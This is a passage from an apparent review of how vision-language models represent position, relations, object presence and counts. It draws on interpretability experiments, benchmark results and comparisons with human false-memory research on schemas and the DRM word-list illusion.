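Liu and colleagues also trained probes at every layer of the language model to read the row and column of each visual token. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probe accuracy peaked around layer 10. To find where the answer to the relation question emerges, they converted the last token's state at each layer directly into scores for the answer options, a method called the logit lens. The scores stayed near chance in the early layers and rose sharply only after layer 19.

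The probes can therefore read position well before the logit lens detects the answer. But they read the positions of patches, which doesn't require information about what the patches show. The logit lens also detects an answer only once it is in the form the output layer uses, so the model may have computed the relation earlier in another form.

A further test, attention knockout, prevented the text tokens from attending to an object's visual tokens. Blocking four layers at a time hurt performance on the boxes most in layers 16 to 23, while relations also depended on several earlier groups of layers. Blocking all layers badly damaged performance on both tasks, and did more harm than blocking random tokens. By contrast, replacing the target's tokens had a small effect, possibly because the text could still attend to the replacements, which kept their positions in the image and could take in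 information from neighbouring tokens. Under knockout, the text can't draw on those positions at all.

To find the attention heads responsible, Liu and colleagues removed the target from up to 50 photographs with image-editing software. They ran the model on the edited photograph, but copied in the output of one head from the original. They measured how much this helped with the mediation fraction:

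MF = (L_edited − L_patched) / (L_edited − L_original)

L is the model's loss on the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. Suppose the loss is 0.5 on the original photograph, 2.0 on the edited one and 1.4 after copying the head's output. The fraction is then (2.0 − 1.4)/(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.4, so copying this head's output reverses 40% of the increase in loss caused by the edit.

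In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ten most important heads for boxes and the ten most important for relations had two in common, and the top 50 for each had three in common. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence of largely separate pathways. However, the model has 784 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share about three on average (50 × 50/784), and two random sets of ten would usually share none. The top ten therefore overlap more than chance predicts, and the top 50 overlap about as much as it predicts. Many of the lower-ranked heads have fractions near zero, so their order may be mostly noise, which would hide any real overlap.

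Switching heads off is a more direct test. Accuracy on each task fell most when its own important heads were off, which is hard to explain if the tasks differ only in how much of one resource they need. But relation accuracy also fell a lot when the localization heads were off. The token-replacement experiments therefore show a dissociation in one direction, while the head experiments show that the tasks partly share processing.

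### How a model encodes position

Without a position code, an encoder would treat an image as an unordered set of patches. LLaVA-1.5 uses a one-dimensional code. It numbers the patches in its 24 by 24 grid row by row, so the patch in row r and column c (both counted from zero) is number 24r + c, and it adds a learned vector for that number to each patch's embedding. Because the grid never changes, the model can learn that patches 30 and 54 are vertical neighbours.

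Qwen2.5-VL uses a two-dimensional code. Attention compares a query vector from one patch with a key vector from another, and the encoder rotates parts of both by angles that depend on the patch's column x and row y. For one pair of horizontal components, q and k, written as complex numbers, the comparison gives

Re[q k* e^(i(x₁ − x₂)θ)]

where θ is a fixed angle per column and k* is the complex conjugate of k. The absolute columns cancel and only the difference x₁ − x₂ remains. Other components do the same for rows.

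Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, tested how much the answers depend on this code. They left every pixel in place but gave each patch the column number of its mirror image. On 383 left/right questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers then matched those it gives for the flipped photograph 93% of the time, compared with 9% with the original column numbers.

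They also mirrored the rows. The table covers questions that the model answered correctly for both the original photograph and the relevant flipped one.

| Part of the code mirrored | Left/right answers changed | Up/down answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 95% | 5% |
| Rows | 8% | 51% |

This is close to a double dissociation within spatial relations. A fault in the column code could cause left/right errors while barely affecting "above" and "below". Removing the column code instead of mirroring it gave a similar result. Left/right accuracy fell to about 50% in three models, while up/down accuracy changed by less than 6 points. Half of the up/down answers did not change when the rows were mirrored, perhaps because models rely more on typical arrangements when judging vertical relations, as earlier work cited by Cui, Yang and colleagues found.

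Because there are only two possible answers, some of the changes may come from disruption rather than reversal. Random reorderings of the columns also changed many answers. Those that reversed the order of the two objects changed 19 to 31 percentage points more answers than those that kept it, so the answers do depend on the order in the code, but less cleanly than the 95% suggests. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 study of small models trained on one-dimensional scenes, shows how a position code can produce the distinction between left and right. In these models, the interaction of position and content made attention vary from one side to the other, and removing that interaction made left and right harder to tell apart.

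The language model assigns its own position numbers to the visual tokens. Mirroring these numbers changed at most 3% of left/right answers. This is weak evidence in Qwen2.5-VL, where mirroring barely changes the rotation angles, but the result also held in InternVL3-2B, where mirroring changes them substantially. Information about left and right therefore seems to come mainly from the encoder.

Position information for each patch still doesn't guarantee the right answer. In most of the errors that remained on unaltered photographs, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question asked about. If it outputs both that the lamp is left of the laptop and that the laptop is left of the lamp, it may have found both objects but not tracked which one the question was about.

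### Spatial codes attached to words

The language model has to connect the positions in the image with the words in the question. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for this connection in the state h of the word for an object. They placed each object in every cell of a 4 by 4 grid, and subtracted its average state over all 16 cells to remove whatever was specific to the object. Averaging the remainder over many objects gave a code for each cell:

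Δ(i, j) = average over objects of [h(object, i, j) − average h(object)]

When plotted along two directions, the codes form roughly the same grid as the cells. The codes also affect answers. Adding one side's code to the word's state and subtracting the other side's code reversed a median of about 64% of left/right answers across 11 models, compared with about 30% for random vectors of the same length.

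In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, wrong answers tended to occur with wrong position codes. When a model misplaces the lamp relative to the laptop, the codes carried by the words "lamp" and "laptop" are often already wrong. This limits the idea that models relate objects without locating them, since these models do seem to use a location for each object. But those locations are cells in a 16-cell grid, which is far coarser than the boxes Liu and colleagues asked for, so the two findings are compatible.

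Strengthening the position signal can also correct errors. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues added the directions found by their probes to every visual token, they corrected 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors on relations in natural photographs, compared with 13% for random directions. They chose the strength separately for each photograph, which inflates the result, but the improvement persisted when they set the strength beforehand using other photographs. A weak or poorly used position signal is therefore a plausible cause of many spatial errors, and it need not affect whether the model detects an object.

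### Naming an object before locating it

Spatial and object errors may still share earlier processing. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) compares localization with naming, in which a model lists the objects in a photograph. An object counts as named if it appears in the list, so the naming score measures omissions but not fabrications.

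Shuffling all the visual tokens before they entered the language model reduced InternVL-3.5-8B's localization score from 73% to 5%, but its naming score only from 83% to 81%. Two LLaVA models showed the same pattern. A model can therefore lose the ability to locate objects and still recognize them. This somewhat resembles Bálint's syndrome, in which people can often recognize an object but not say where it is.

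Locating an object without identifying it seems harder. Switching off the heads most important for naming also badly damaged localization, and the top 50 heads for the two tasks shared between 15 and 20, compared with about two expected by chance. Knockout experiments suggested that both tasks depend on early layers and that localization needs further processing after them. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the models identify an object first and then locate it. If they are right, a model that fails to recognize an object will often misplace it too, so object errors will cause some spatial errors.

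Models differ in how they find an object's edges. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied some of an object's tokens into the area around it, the predicted box grew to match, even though the copies made no sense as a picture. They describe the tokens as a container that marks the object's extent, however the tokens inside are arranged. When the tokens within the object were shuffled, the LLaVA models lost less than 2 points of localization accuracy, which supports this description. The same shuffling reduced InternVL-3.5-8B's accuracy from 73% to 38%, so its boxes do depend on the arrangement.

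The shuffling results also suggest that models use different information about position to predict boxes than to judge spatial relations. Box predictions collapsed when the tokens were shuffled, but Cui, Yang and colleagues found that mirroring the token order changed no more than 3% of left/right answers. However, these results come from different models, and shuffling is far more disruptive than mirroring. Testing one model on both tasks with mirrored tokens would show whether the difference is real.

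### Three-dimensional relations

Recent models correctly answer most questions about the photographs in What's Up, which show a few objects side by side. Questions about depth remain harder. Kang and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the codes that shift answers between "above" and "below" also shift them between "in front" and "behind", as if depth were height in the picture.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested whether more capable models make similar substitutions. The benchmark consists of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes on a flat floor, and statements about five relations. In one scene, a cube is 132 pixels wide in the image and the gap between two other objects is 60, because the cube is closer to the camera. On the floor, the cube measures 1.12 units and the gap 1.85, so the cube would fit through. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would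 not, but all three answered correctly when shown a map of the scene from above.

For each relation, a simple cue in the picture, such as comparing widths in pixels, gives the right answer to exactly half the statements. The difference in accuracy between these statements and the rest, which Dan calls the shortcut gap, shows how closely the answers follow the picture. On scenes of medium difficulty, with little reasoning before the answer, the gap was 21 points for Opus 5.5, 35 for GPT-5.5 and 25 for Gemini. For "between" and "touching", the misleading statements were also harder in other ways, so "fits" gives the clearest evidence. This table shows its gap in percentage points:

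| Information given | Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 32 | 65 | 45 |
| Picture, pixel measurements and distances from the camera | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Positions on the floor and exact definitions, no picture | −2 | 0 | 0 |

When given floor positions and definitions, the models answered at least 99% of all statements correctly. They can therefore apply the relations, and most of their errors on "fits" arise earlier, when they estimate sizes and distances from the picture. These errors differ from the counting errors that arise when a model turns an available total into a number. More reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading "fits" statements from 33%, which is worse than guessing, to 57%.

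In real photographs, the layout of the picture rarely conflicts with the layout of the scene, which can hide this weakness. When Dan asked which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera, Opus 5.5 got 98% of the questions right. The closer object is usually also lower in the picture. On the 88 of 600 photographs where it isn't, the three models' accuracy was 10 to 22 percentage points lower than on the rest.

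Dan also had the models draw maps of the scenes from above. The maps mostly put the objects in the right order of depth but squashed the distances, which is to say that they kept a categorical relation and distorted a coordinate one. To measure the distortion, let c be the share of the true depth, relative to width, that remains if one copies positions straight from the picture, and m the share that remains in the model's map. The constancy index is

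ln(m/c) / ln(1/c)

The score is 0 for a copy of the picture and 1 for a correct map. It is about 0.6 when c = 0.61 and m = 0.83, which are typical values for Opus 5.5 on the medium scenes. GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored close to 0. By Dan's reading of earlier experiments, people judging shapes on the ground in real scenes score about 0.5, but nobody has tested people on these pictures.

The squashed maps are only weakly related to the wrong answers. Across the misleading "fits" statements, the correlation between errors in the map and errors in the answer ranged from −0.18 to 0.23. As with the boxes in Liu's experiment, the locations a model gives for objects poorly predict whether it will relate them correctly.

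Dan could not examine the internals of the three commercial models. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, probes recovered the objects' depths accurately, explaining 93% of the variance, but the maps the model drew kept only a quarter of the true depth relative to width. Probes similarly find correct counts in models that miscount, and this result calls for the same caution. A statistical model given only pixel measurements explained slightly more of the variance in depth, 95%, so the probe may have computed a layout that Qwen3-VL-4B itself never did.

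## Absent objects: false memory for rooms and false reports from images

People sometimes remember objects that were never there, usually ones that belong in that kind of place. Psychologists explain these errors by schemas, stored knowledge of what a kind of scene usually contains. Researchers often explain a vision-language model's fabrications similarly, arguing that the model reports an absent mouse because it has learned that desks with laptops tend to have one. If they are right, some object errors come from expectation rather than from the faults in number output or position coding that cause some counting and spatial errors.

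### False memories of offices and word lists

In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Brewer and Treyens had people wait briefly in a graduate student's office, then took them to another room and asked them to recall what the office contained. This memory test was the purpose of the study, though the wait had seemed incidental. People reported books, although the office had none. Macmillan's *False Memories of a Psychology Professor’s Office*, a textbook summary, also lists a filing cabinet, a telephone, a lamp, pens, pencils and a coffee cup among the objects they wrongly recalled.

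Expectation also helped people remember objects that were in the room. According to Persaud, Macias and Bonawitz (2025), in *Expectation-[in]congruence differentially impacts recall and recognition of object features*, people recalled and recognized objects that belong in an office better than objects that don't. So they were more likely to report typical office objects whether or not the room contained them.

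Most modern theories of schemas go back to a 1932 book by Frederic Bartlett. Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, find two accounts of recall in it. In Bartlett's official account, a visit to an office changes the person's schema for offices but leaves no separate record, so recalling the visit means working out what was probably there. This explains why people recall books that weren't there, but not how anyone could remember a detail outside the schema, such as the make of the typewriter. When Bartlett discussed experiments, he described recall as combining the schema with a specific record of the event, and almost all later theorists have adopted some form of this second account. It suggests that errors should become more common as the record gets weaker.

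Word lists produce a similar illusion. People study a list such as "rest, doze, slumber, bed, nap, dream, snore", and later claim that it included "sleep". Psychologists call this the DRM illusion, after Deese, Roediger and McDermott, and call the missing word a lure. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people accepted lures 70% of the time. The usual explanation is that people store the gist of the list, and "sleep" fits the gist as well as the words that were on it.

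### How rarely people add objects

*Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall* (Bainbridge, Hall and Baker, 2019) found that people added very few typical objects to their memories of scenes, fewer than these experiments might suggest. Thirty people studied 30 photographs of scenes for 10 seconds each, spent 11 minutes on a demanding task with digits, and then drew as many of the scenes as they could, 12 on average. Online judges compared the drawings with the photographs and found an average of 7 correct objects per scene and only 0.19 wrong ones, or about one for every five drawings. The most common additions were windows, buildings, trees and the sun.

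Some of those additions may not be false memories. Another group drew the scenes with the photographs in front of them and still added 0.06 objects per image, including a cactus in a desert that had none. A group that drew each scene one second after studying it added 0.04. People seem to take a little artistic licence, so the figure of 0.19 probably overstates false memory.

The figure is low even though people could have drawn many wrong objects. Bainbridge and colleagues gave 15 other people only the name of each kind of scene, such as "kitchen", and asked them to draw one. These people drew an average of 58 objects that were not in the photographs, whereas those who drew from memory added fewer than two over the whole experiment.

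Recognition tests can give low error rates too. In *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* (Yacoby, Greve and colleagues, 2026), people saw 200 scenes, each with one added object, and later judged 400 objects as old or new. Every new object suited one of the scenes. Across four experiments, people recognized 50% to 67% of the old objects but called only 5% or 6% of the new ones old. They could also answer "don't know", which they did for 11% to 24% of the new objects. Without that option, the error rate would probably have been higher.

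The effect may have been larger in the office partly because people weren't trying to remember it, whereas Bainbridge and Yacoby both told people in advance that a memory test would follow. If people remembered less of the office, they would rely more on the schema to fill in the rest, as the combined account of recall suggests. But the experiments also used different materials and questions, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered.

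### Testing models with expected and unexpected objects

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tested whether models also tend to report what is usual. For each photograph they chose one object that was present and two that were absent. In a photograph of a baseball game, for example, the present object was a bat. One of the absent objects, a statue, was a random choice, while the other, a baseball cap, is common in such scenes. The model had to answer yes or no to whether each was in the image. (Their benchmark is called HalluScope, like the unrelated one by Jin and colleagues.)

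To find the expected object, they measured how often pairs of objects appear together, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose 5% of images contain a computer mouse, 10% contain a laptop and 4% contain both. If the two were unrelated, 0.5% would contain both. The actual share is 8 times that, so the PMI is log 8. For each absent object, Khayatan and colleagues added up its PMI with every object in the photograph, then chose the absent object with the highest total.

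They also asked about the expected object as if it were present, such as what logo appears on the batter's cap. A model answers correctly only if it points out that there is no cap. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Expected absent object | Question that assumes the expected object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9% | 89.2% | 58.5% | 5.9% |
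| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3% | 96.6% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1% | 95.2% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

LLaVA-1.5-7B falsely reported 41.5% of the expected objects but only 10.8% of the random ones. The two Qwen models made fewer errors, but they also did worse on expected objects. All three models therefore resemble the people in the office, who added expected objects such as books rather than unrelated ones.

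Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models see well enough, because they do well on present objects and random absent ones, and that most errors come from learned associations and the wording of the question. However, a model could do well on those objects without seeing any of them individually. The present object was the one most strongly associated with the expected absent object, as a bat is with a cap. A model that recognized only "baseball game" would therefore answer yes to the bat, no to the statue and yes to the cap. It would be right about nearly every present object and random absent object, and wrong about nearly every expected absent one. The models did much better than that on expected absent objects, so they use more than the type of scene. But a model may need finer vision to tell whether a player is wearing a cap than to rule out a statue.

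Errors in the labels may also have lowered the scores on expected objects. An object detector checked which objects were present, and a vision-language model settled the uncertain cases. In an image of a baseball game, an overlooked object is more likely to be a cap than a statue, so more of the caps labeled absent may really be there. The model that settled uncertain cases came from the Qwen2-VL family, which may be why Qwen2-VL-7B did better than its successor on expected objects.

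The link to training is also indirect. Khayatan and colleagues measured which objects appear together in annotated photographs, but did not change the models' training data. The models plausibly learned similar associations, since photographs of desks probably often include computer mice in other datasets too. A direct test would be to train two models on data that differ only in how often such pairs occur together.

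The last column of the table is not directly comparable with the others. The model can simply answer "no" to a yes/no question, but it has to challenge a question about the logo on a cap without being prompted. Even so, LLaVA-1.5-7B challenged only 6% of these questions, although it correctly said that most of the same objects were absent when asked about them directly.

### Sensitivity and criterion

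A model biased toward answering yes will report many absent objects, even if it is good at detecting objects. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this bias from the ability to tell whether an object is present. The theory assumes that an observer answers yes when the evidence for the object exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The evidence tends to be stronger when the object is present, but it varies, so the two cases overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the evidence in the two cases is on average.

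A hit is a "yes" to a present object, and a false alarm is a "yes" to an absent one. If the evidence follows bell curves of the same width in both cases, the rates of hits (H) and false alarms (F) give the sensitivity d′ and the criterion c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. A negative c means the observer leans towards answering yes.

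Suppose that a model has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, and that a remedy changes these to 0.80 and 0.10. If half of the questions are about present objects, we get:

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 0.90 | 0.20 | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| After the remedy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 85% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

The remedy halved the fabrications but doubled the omissions, from 10% to 20% of present objects. The model answers yes less often, but it is no better at telling present objects from absent ones. A benchmark that counted only fabrications would show a large improvement.

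Khayatan and colleagues got a very similar result when they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to make fewer false reports. They used 20,000 examples, each with an image, a question and two answers, and trained the model to prefer the answer that better matched the image. Pairs of answers that clearly disagreed counted up to three times as much as pairs that said nearly the same thing. After training, the model's accuracy on objects that were expected but absent rose from 58.5% to 81.3%, but its accuracy on present objects fell from 94.9% to 84.3%.

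By the formulas above, its sensitivity for these objects barely changed, from 1.85 to 1.90, while its criterion moved from −0.71 to −0.06. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of object still rose from 77% to 83%, because the original model was strongly biased towards answering yes and a more neutral criterion corrected more answers than it spoiled. Two earlier training methods in the same comparison, OPA-DPO and SENTINEL, also moved the criterion and left sensitivity at about 1.8. Khayatan and colleagues acknowledge that their training makes the model more cautious, and argue that this is worthwhile where a false report does more harm than an omission.

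Caution explains only part of the benefit. The same training hardly changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answers to the yes/no questions, but the model went from rejecting 58% of false assumptions to rejecting 83%. On CP-Bench, which includes questions that correctly assume an object is present, the share of true assumptions it accepted fell from 88% to 70%, while the share of false ones it rejected rose from 19% to 75%. A change of criterion alone can't explain these results, because d′ rose from 0.3 to 1.2. Accepting a false assumption therefore seems to have a cause that a test of simple recognition can miss.

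For LLaVA-1.5-7B, d′ was 2.87 with random absent objects and 1.85 with expected ones. Signal detection theory suggests two ways expectation could cause a fabrication. The photograph may contain more apparent evidence for a cap than for a statue, or the model may have a lower threshold for reporting a cap. If the threshold is lower, the model should also miss fewer expected objects than unexpected ones when both are present. People showed an advantage of this kind in Yacoby's first experiment, where they recognized 73% of the objects they had found highly expected and 64% of those they had found highly surprising. Khayatan and colleagues chose present objects for their associations, so their results include no unexpected ones for comparison.

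A model's criterion for saying yes can also affect its answers to questions about number and position that propose an answer, such as "Are there four pencils?" It cannot explain why a model answers "four" when asked how many pencils there are. Errors on open questions about number and position therefore cannot be due to this cause of object errors.

### Whether omissions and fabrications have separate causes

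A vision-language model can omit an object that is in an image or fabricate one that isn't. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that these errors arise differently. According to the paper, a model omits an object when it has picked up the object's visual features but has too little confidence in them, and fabricates one when it mistakes the features of one object for those of another that often appears beside it.

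Si and colleagues illustrate this with the model's localization heads, attention heads that earlier work found to focus on the object named in the text. In one photograph, a person holds a spoon and these heads attend to it, but the model answers that there is no spoon. Another photograph shows a bathroom with a toilet but no sink. The model reports a sink, and Si and colleagues infer that it took part of the toilet as evidence for one.

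These examples are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. A head may attend to the spoon because a hand is holding something there, even if the model doesn't recognize the object as a spoon. A probe trained to detect spoons would be a better test. If it succeeded on images where the model answered that there was no spoon, the encoder would have preserved the information, as probes suggest it often does when models miscount.

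Si and colleagues then changed the model's attention directly. They divided each image into regions that the localization heads attended to strongly and regions they attended to weakly. Increasing attention to the strongly attended regions made the model more likely to say yes, while increasing attention to the weakly attended ones made it more likely to say no. Both effects occurred whether or not the object was present.

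This result is hard to reconcile with fully separate causes. An intervention that moves all answers towards yes reduces omissions and increases fabrications, as lowering the threshold for saying yes would. Si and colleagues found such a trade-off with contrastive decoding, which compares the model's answers to a clear and a distorted image. They take this as evidence against a single cause, but a model that compares a single measure of evidence with a movable threshold would show the same trade-off. The two errors may still differ in how the evidence goes wrong, with too little for the spoon and misleading evidence for the sink, before both go through the same decision step.

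Their own remedy tries to avoid the trade-off. It relies on their observation that the most attended tokens tend to lie close together when the object is present, and to be scattered when it is absent. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the 25% of visual tokens that receive the most attention and find their centre.
2. Slightly increase attention to a square of the same total size around that centre.
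3. Record how this changes the output of each attention head.
4. Add four times that change to the outputs of the most important quarter of the heads.

If the object is present, the square mostly covers it, so the extra attention should make the model more likely to answer yes. If the object is absent, the square also includes regions that received little attention, which should make the model more likely to answer no.

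On POPE, an older benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, the remedy raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 2.2 to 2.8 percentage points. POPE has equal numbers of present and absent objects, so we can work out the hit and false-alarm rates from the accuracy and F1 scores that Si and colleagues report. On the questions where the absent objects are ones that often accompany what is shown, false alarms fell from 9% to 6% and hits rose from 76% to 78%. Sensitivity increased from about 2.05 to 2.29, which a change of criterion could not produce. When Si and colleagues applied the extra attention to the most attended tokens themselves instead of the square, accuracy on these questions fell below the untreated model's. The scatter of attention thus seems to carry some information about whether an object is there.

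The same calculation conflicts with Si and colleagues' assumption that fabrications greatly outnumber omissions on these questions. The untreated model missed 24% of present objects and fabricated only 9% of absent ones. On Khayatan's questions, the same model fabricated 41.5% of expected but absent objects and missed only 5% of present ones. Which error a model makes more often therefore depends heavily on which objects a test includes and how it asks about them.

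### A false memory with the image still available

The people in the office study answered from memory in another room. A vision-language model of the usual design still has access to the image when it answers, because the visual tokens stay in the sequence and attention can draw on them for each word. If it reports a mouse that isn't there, forgetting is not the cause. The encoder may have lost the relevant detail before the language model received anything, much as a person might not have seen the desk clearly. Or the detail may be available and the model may fail to use it.

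The fairest human comparison is therefore with the people who drew a photograph while looking at it. They drew about 9 correct objects per image and 0.06 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of the objects they drew were absent from the photograph. In Khayatan's tests, 14% of the objects LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned when describing a photograph were absent, as were 7% of those Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned. The photographs and scoring differed, and drawing an object takes more effort than mentioning it, but the gaps are large. People's expectations mostly cause errors when the scene is gone or they have barely looked at it, whereas the models make errors with the image still in their input.

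Language models provide a useful test because researchers can give them the same word lists as people and keep the words available when they answer. de Langis and colleagues put 12 lists in the first message of a conversation and then asked six open models about individual words. The largest model in each of three families rejected at least 98.9% of the lures, which people accept 70% of the time. Gemma-2-9B accepted 20% of the lures but no unrelated words, so it showed the illusion, though more weakly than people do. Qwen2-7B accepted about a third of both the lures and the unrelated words, so it had a general bias toward answering yes.

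*The Price of Meaning* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with a search system that stores each word as a vector representing its meaning. The search system accepted 58% of lures at a threshold that excluded all unrelated words. The language model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the list in its input and accepted none.

They also prove that a system of the first sort cannot always avoid the illusion. Suppose that it scores each word by a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector, and accepts any word that scores at least τ. If the vector for "sleep" is an average of the vectors for the studied words, its score is the same average of their scores:

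score(sleep) = a₁ score(bed) + a₂ score(rest) + a₃ score(nap) + …

The weights a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are positive and add up to 1. If every studied word scores at least τ, so does the lure, "sleep", and no threshold can accept all the studied words and reject it. The result still holds if the lure is only close to such an average, provided the studied words clear the threshold by a large enough margin. People have no record of the literal sequence of words, but Ray Barman and colleagues, who declare a financial interest in Dynamis Labs, argue that a language model escapes this result because it can check that sequence.

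Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested nearly the same idea inside single models. Hybrid models combine two ways of carrying text forward. Their attention layers store separate entries for every token, which later tokens can look up. Their recurrent layers compress everything so far into a state of fixed size. The researchers had each model process a word list, erased one of these two stores, and then asked whether a particular word had been on the list. This table shows how often the models wrongly said yes:

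| Model | Lures, recurrent state only | Unrelated words, recurrent state only | Lures, attention only | Unrelated words, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 29% | 20% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 60% | 56% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 32% | 11% |

With both stores intact, all six models rejected every lure. In the two smaller Qwen models, the recurrent state alone produced an illusion at least as strong as in people, and attention alone produced almost none. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 98% of the words on the list and 87% of the lures, so it kept the theme of the list but little about which words were on it. In a separate test, models with only the recurrent state could almost never retrieve a specific item from a list.

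The larger models fit this division less well. Using attention alone, Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60% of lures but also 56% of unrelated words, which suggests a low threshold for accepting any word more than a false memory. Qwen3.5-27B accepted the same share of lures with either store alone. The intervention may be part of the problem, since these models were not trained with a store erased. With the recurrent state alone, though, all six models falsely accepted many more lures than unrelated words.

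The recurrent state thus behaves somewhat like a schema, and the attention entries somewhat like the specific record that Bartlett's official account left out. Keeping that record almost entirely prevented the illusion in most of the text models, although Gemma-2-9B accepted some lures even with the lists in its input. Vision-language models such as LLaVA-1.5 keep a separate entry for every visual token, but they still report expected objects that are absent.

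One possible reason is that a word list allows an exact match and an image does not. The model can match the token for "sleep" against the list, but no visual token is labeled "mouse", so the answer depends on whether any of 576 vectors resembles a mouse closely enough. This is closer to a search by meaning, in which an absent object that fits the scene can score as high as one that is present. If this explanation is right, a model should falsely report a mouse more often from a picture of a desk than from a written list of everything on it.

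## Wrong counts and wrong relations caused by expectation

A model may answer that a five-legged dog has four legs, or that a picture of seventeen dots has fifteen. Both are counting errors, but their causes may differ. Almost every dog in the training data had four legs, so the model could answer "four" without counting, but it has no similar reason to expect fifteen dots. Expectation can also lead a model to report a computer mouse that isn't in the picture, because desks usually have one.

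### Familiar things with an unusual number of parts

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things to see whether models would notice. They used an image generator to add one leg to 23 kinds of bird and 68 kinds of mammal. They also changed the logos of shoe and car brands, and added, removed or replaced parts of flags, chess positions and game boards. Then they asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

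Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1, answered every question about 66 unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 2% for animals, 6% for logos, 9% for flags and 26% for chess pieces. Of their wrong leg counts, 94% were the animal's usual number. People can count the legs almost perfectly after looking at an image for two seconds.

The perfect scores on unaltered images show that the models had learned the usual numbers, but don't show that they could count the parts. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 85% on chess pieces but only 5% on animals.

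*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of images made to differ only in the number of one part, such as a cottage with the usual one chimney and an altered version with three. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models averaged 91.6% on the usual images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 scored highest on the usual images, at 97%, but only 48% on the altered ones. Allowing four of the open models to reason before answering raised their accuracy on altered images by about 4 points.

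These scores are much higher than those in Vo's experiment, but the tests differ too much for the comparison to show whether models have improved. *CounterCount* offered four possible answers and included larger changes to the number of parts.

### Prompts that overstate the number

Expectation can also come from the prompt. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to count the objects in photographs. For each photograph that a model counted correctly, they then asked it to describe one to five more objects than were there, such as "the four waterlilies" in a photograph of three.

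With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. They accepted the prompt's overstated number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more objects, they accepted it in up to 80% or 90% of cases, and the size of the overstatement hardly mattered. In a more extreme test, models described 59 cats in a photograph of nine.

Rudman and colleagues attribute the change to the models' confidence. On the plain counting question, the models gave the correct number a high probability for up to four objects. With five or more, that probability fell and the neighbouring numbers became more likely. When a model gives six only a slightly higher probability than seven, a prompt that mentions seven can easily change its answer.

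Confidence only partly explains why the models followed the prompt. Across individual photographs, the correlation between these probabilities and following the prompt was 0.46 for Janus-Pro, 0.37 for Qwen2-VL and only 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision. Uncertainty about whether there are eight, nine or ten cats also doesn't explain an answer of 59. The models seem to have copied that number from the prompt without comparing it with the image.

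To find the components responsible, the researchers switched off attention heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average over all tokens. They then switched off the most effective heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. This table shows the results before and after:

| | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompt: gave the prompt's number | 43% → 1% | 57% → 3% | 64% → 10% |
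| Misleading prompt: gave the true number | 46% → 78% | 38% → 71% | 31% → 71% |
| Plain question: gave the true number | 77% → 81% | 78% → 79% | 80% → 79% |

Accuracy on the plain question barely changed in two of the models and rose by 4 points in the third. The heads therefore aren't needed for counting, and most ordinary miscounts don't depend on them. They mainly help copy the prompt's number into the answer.

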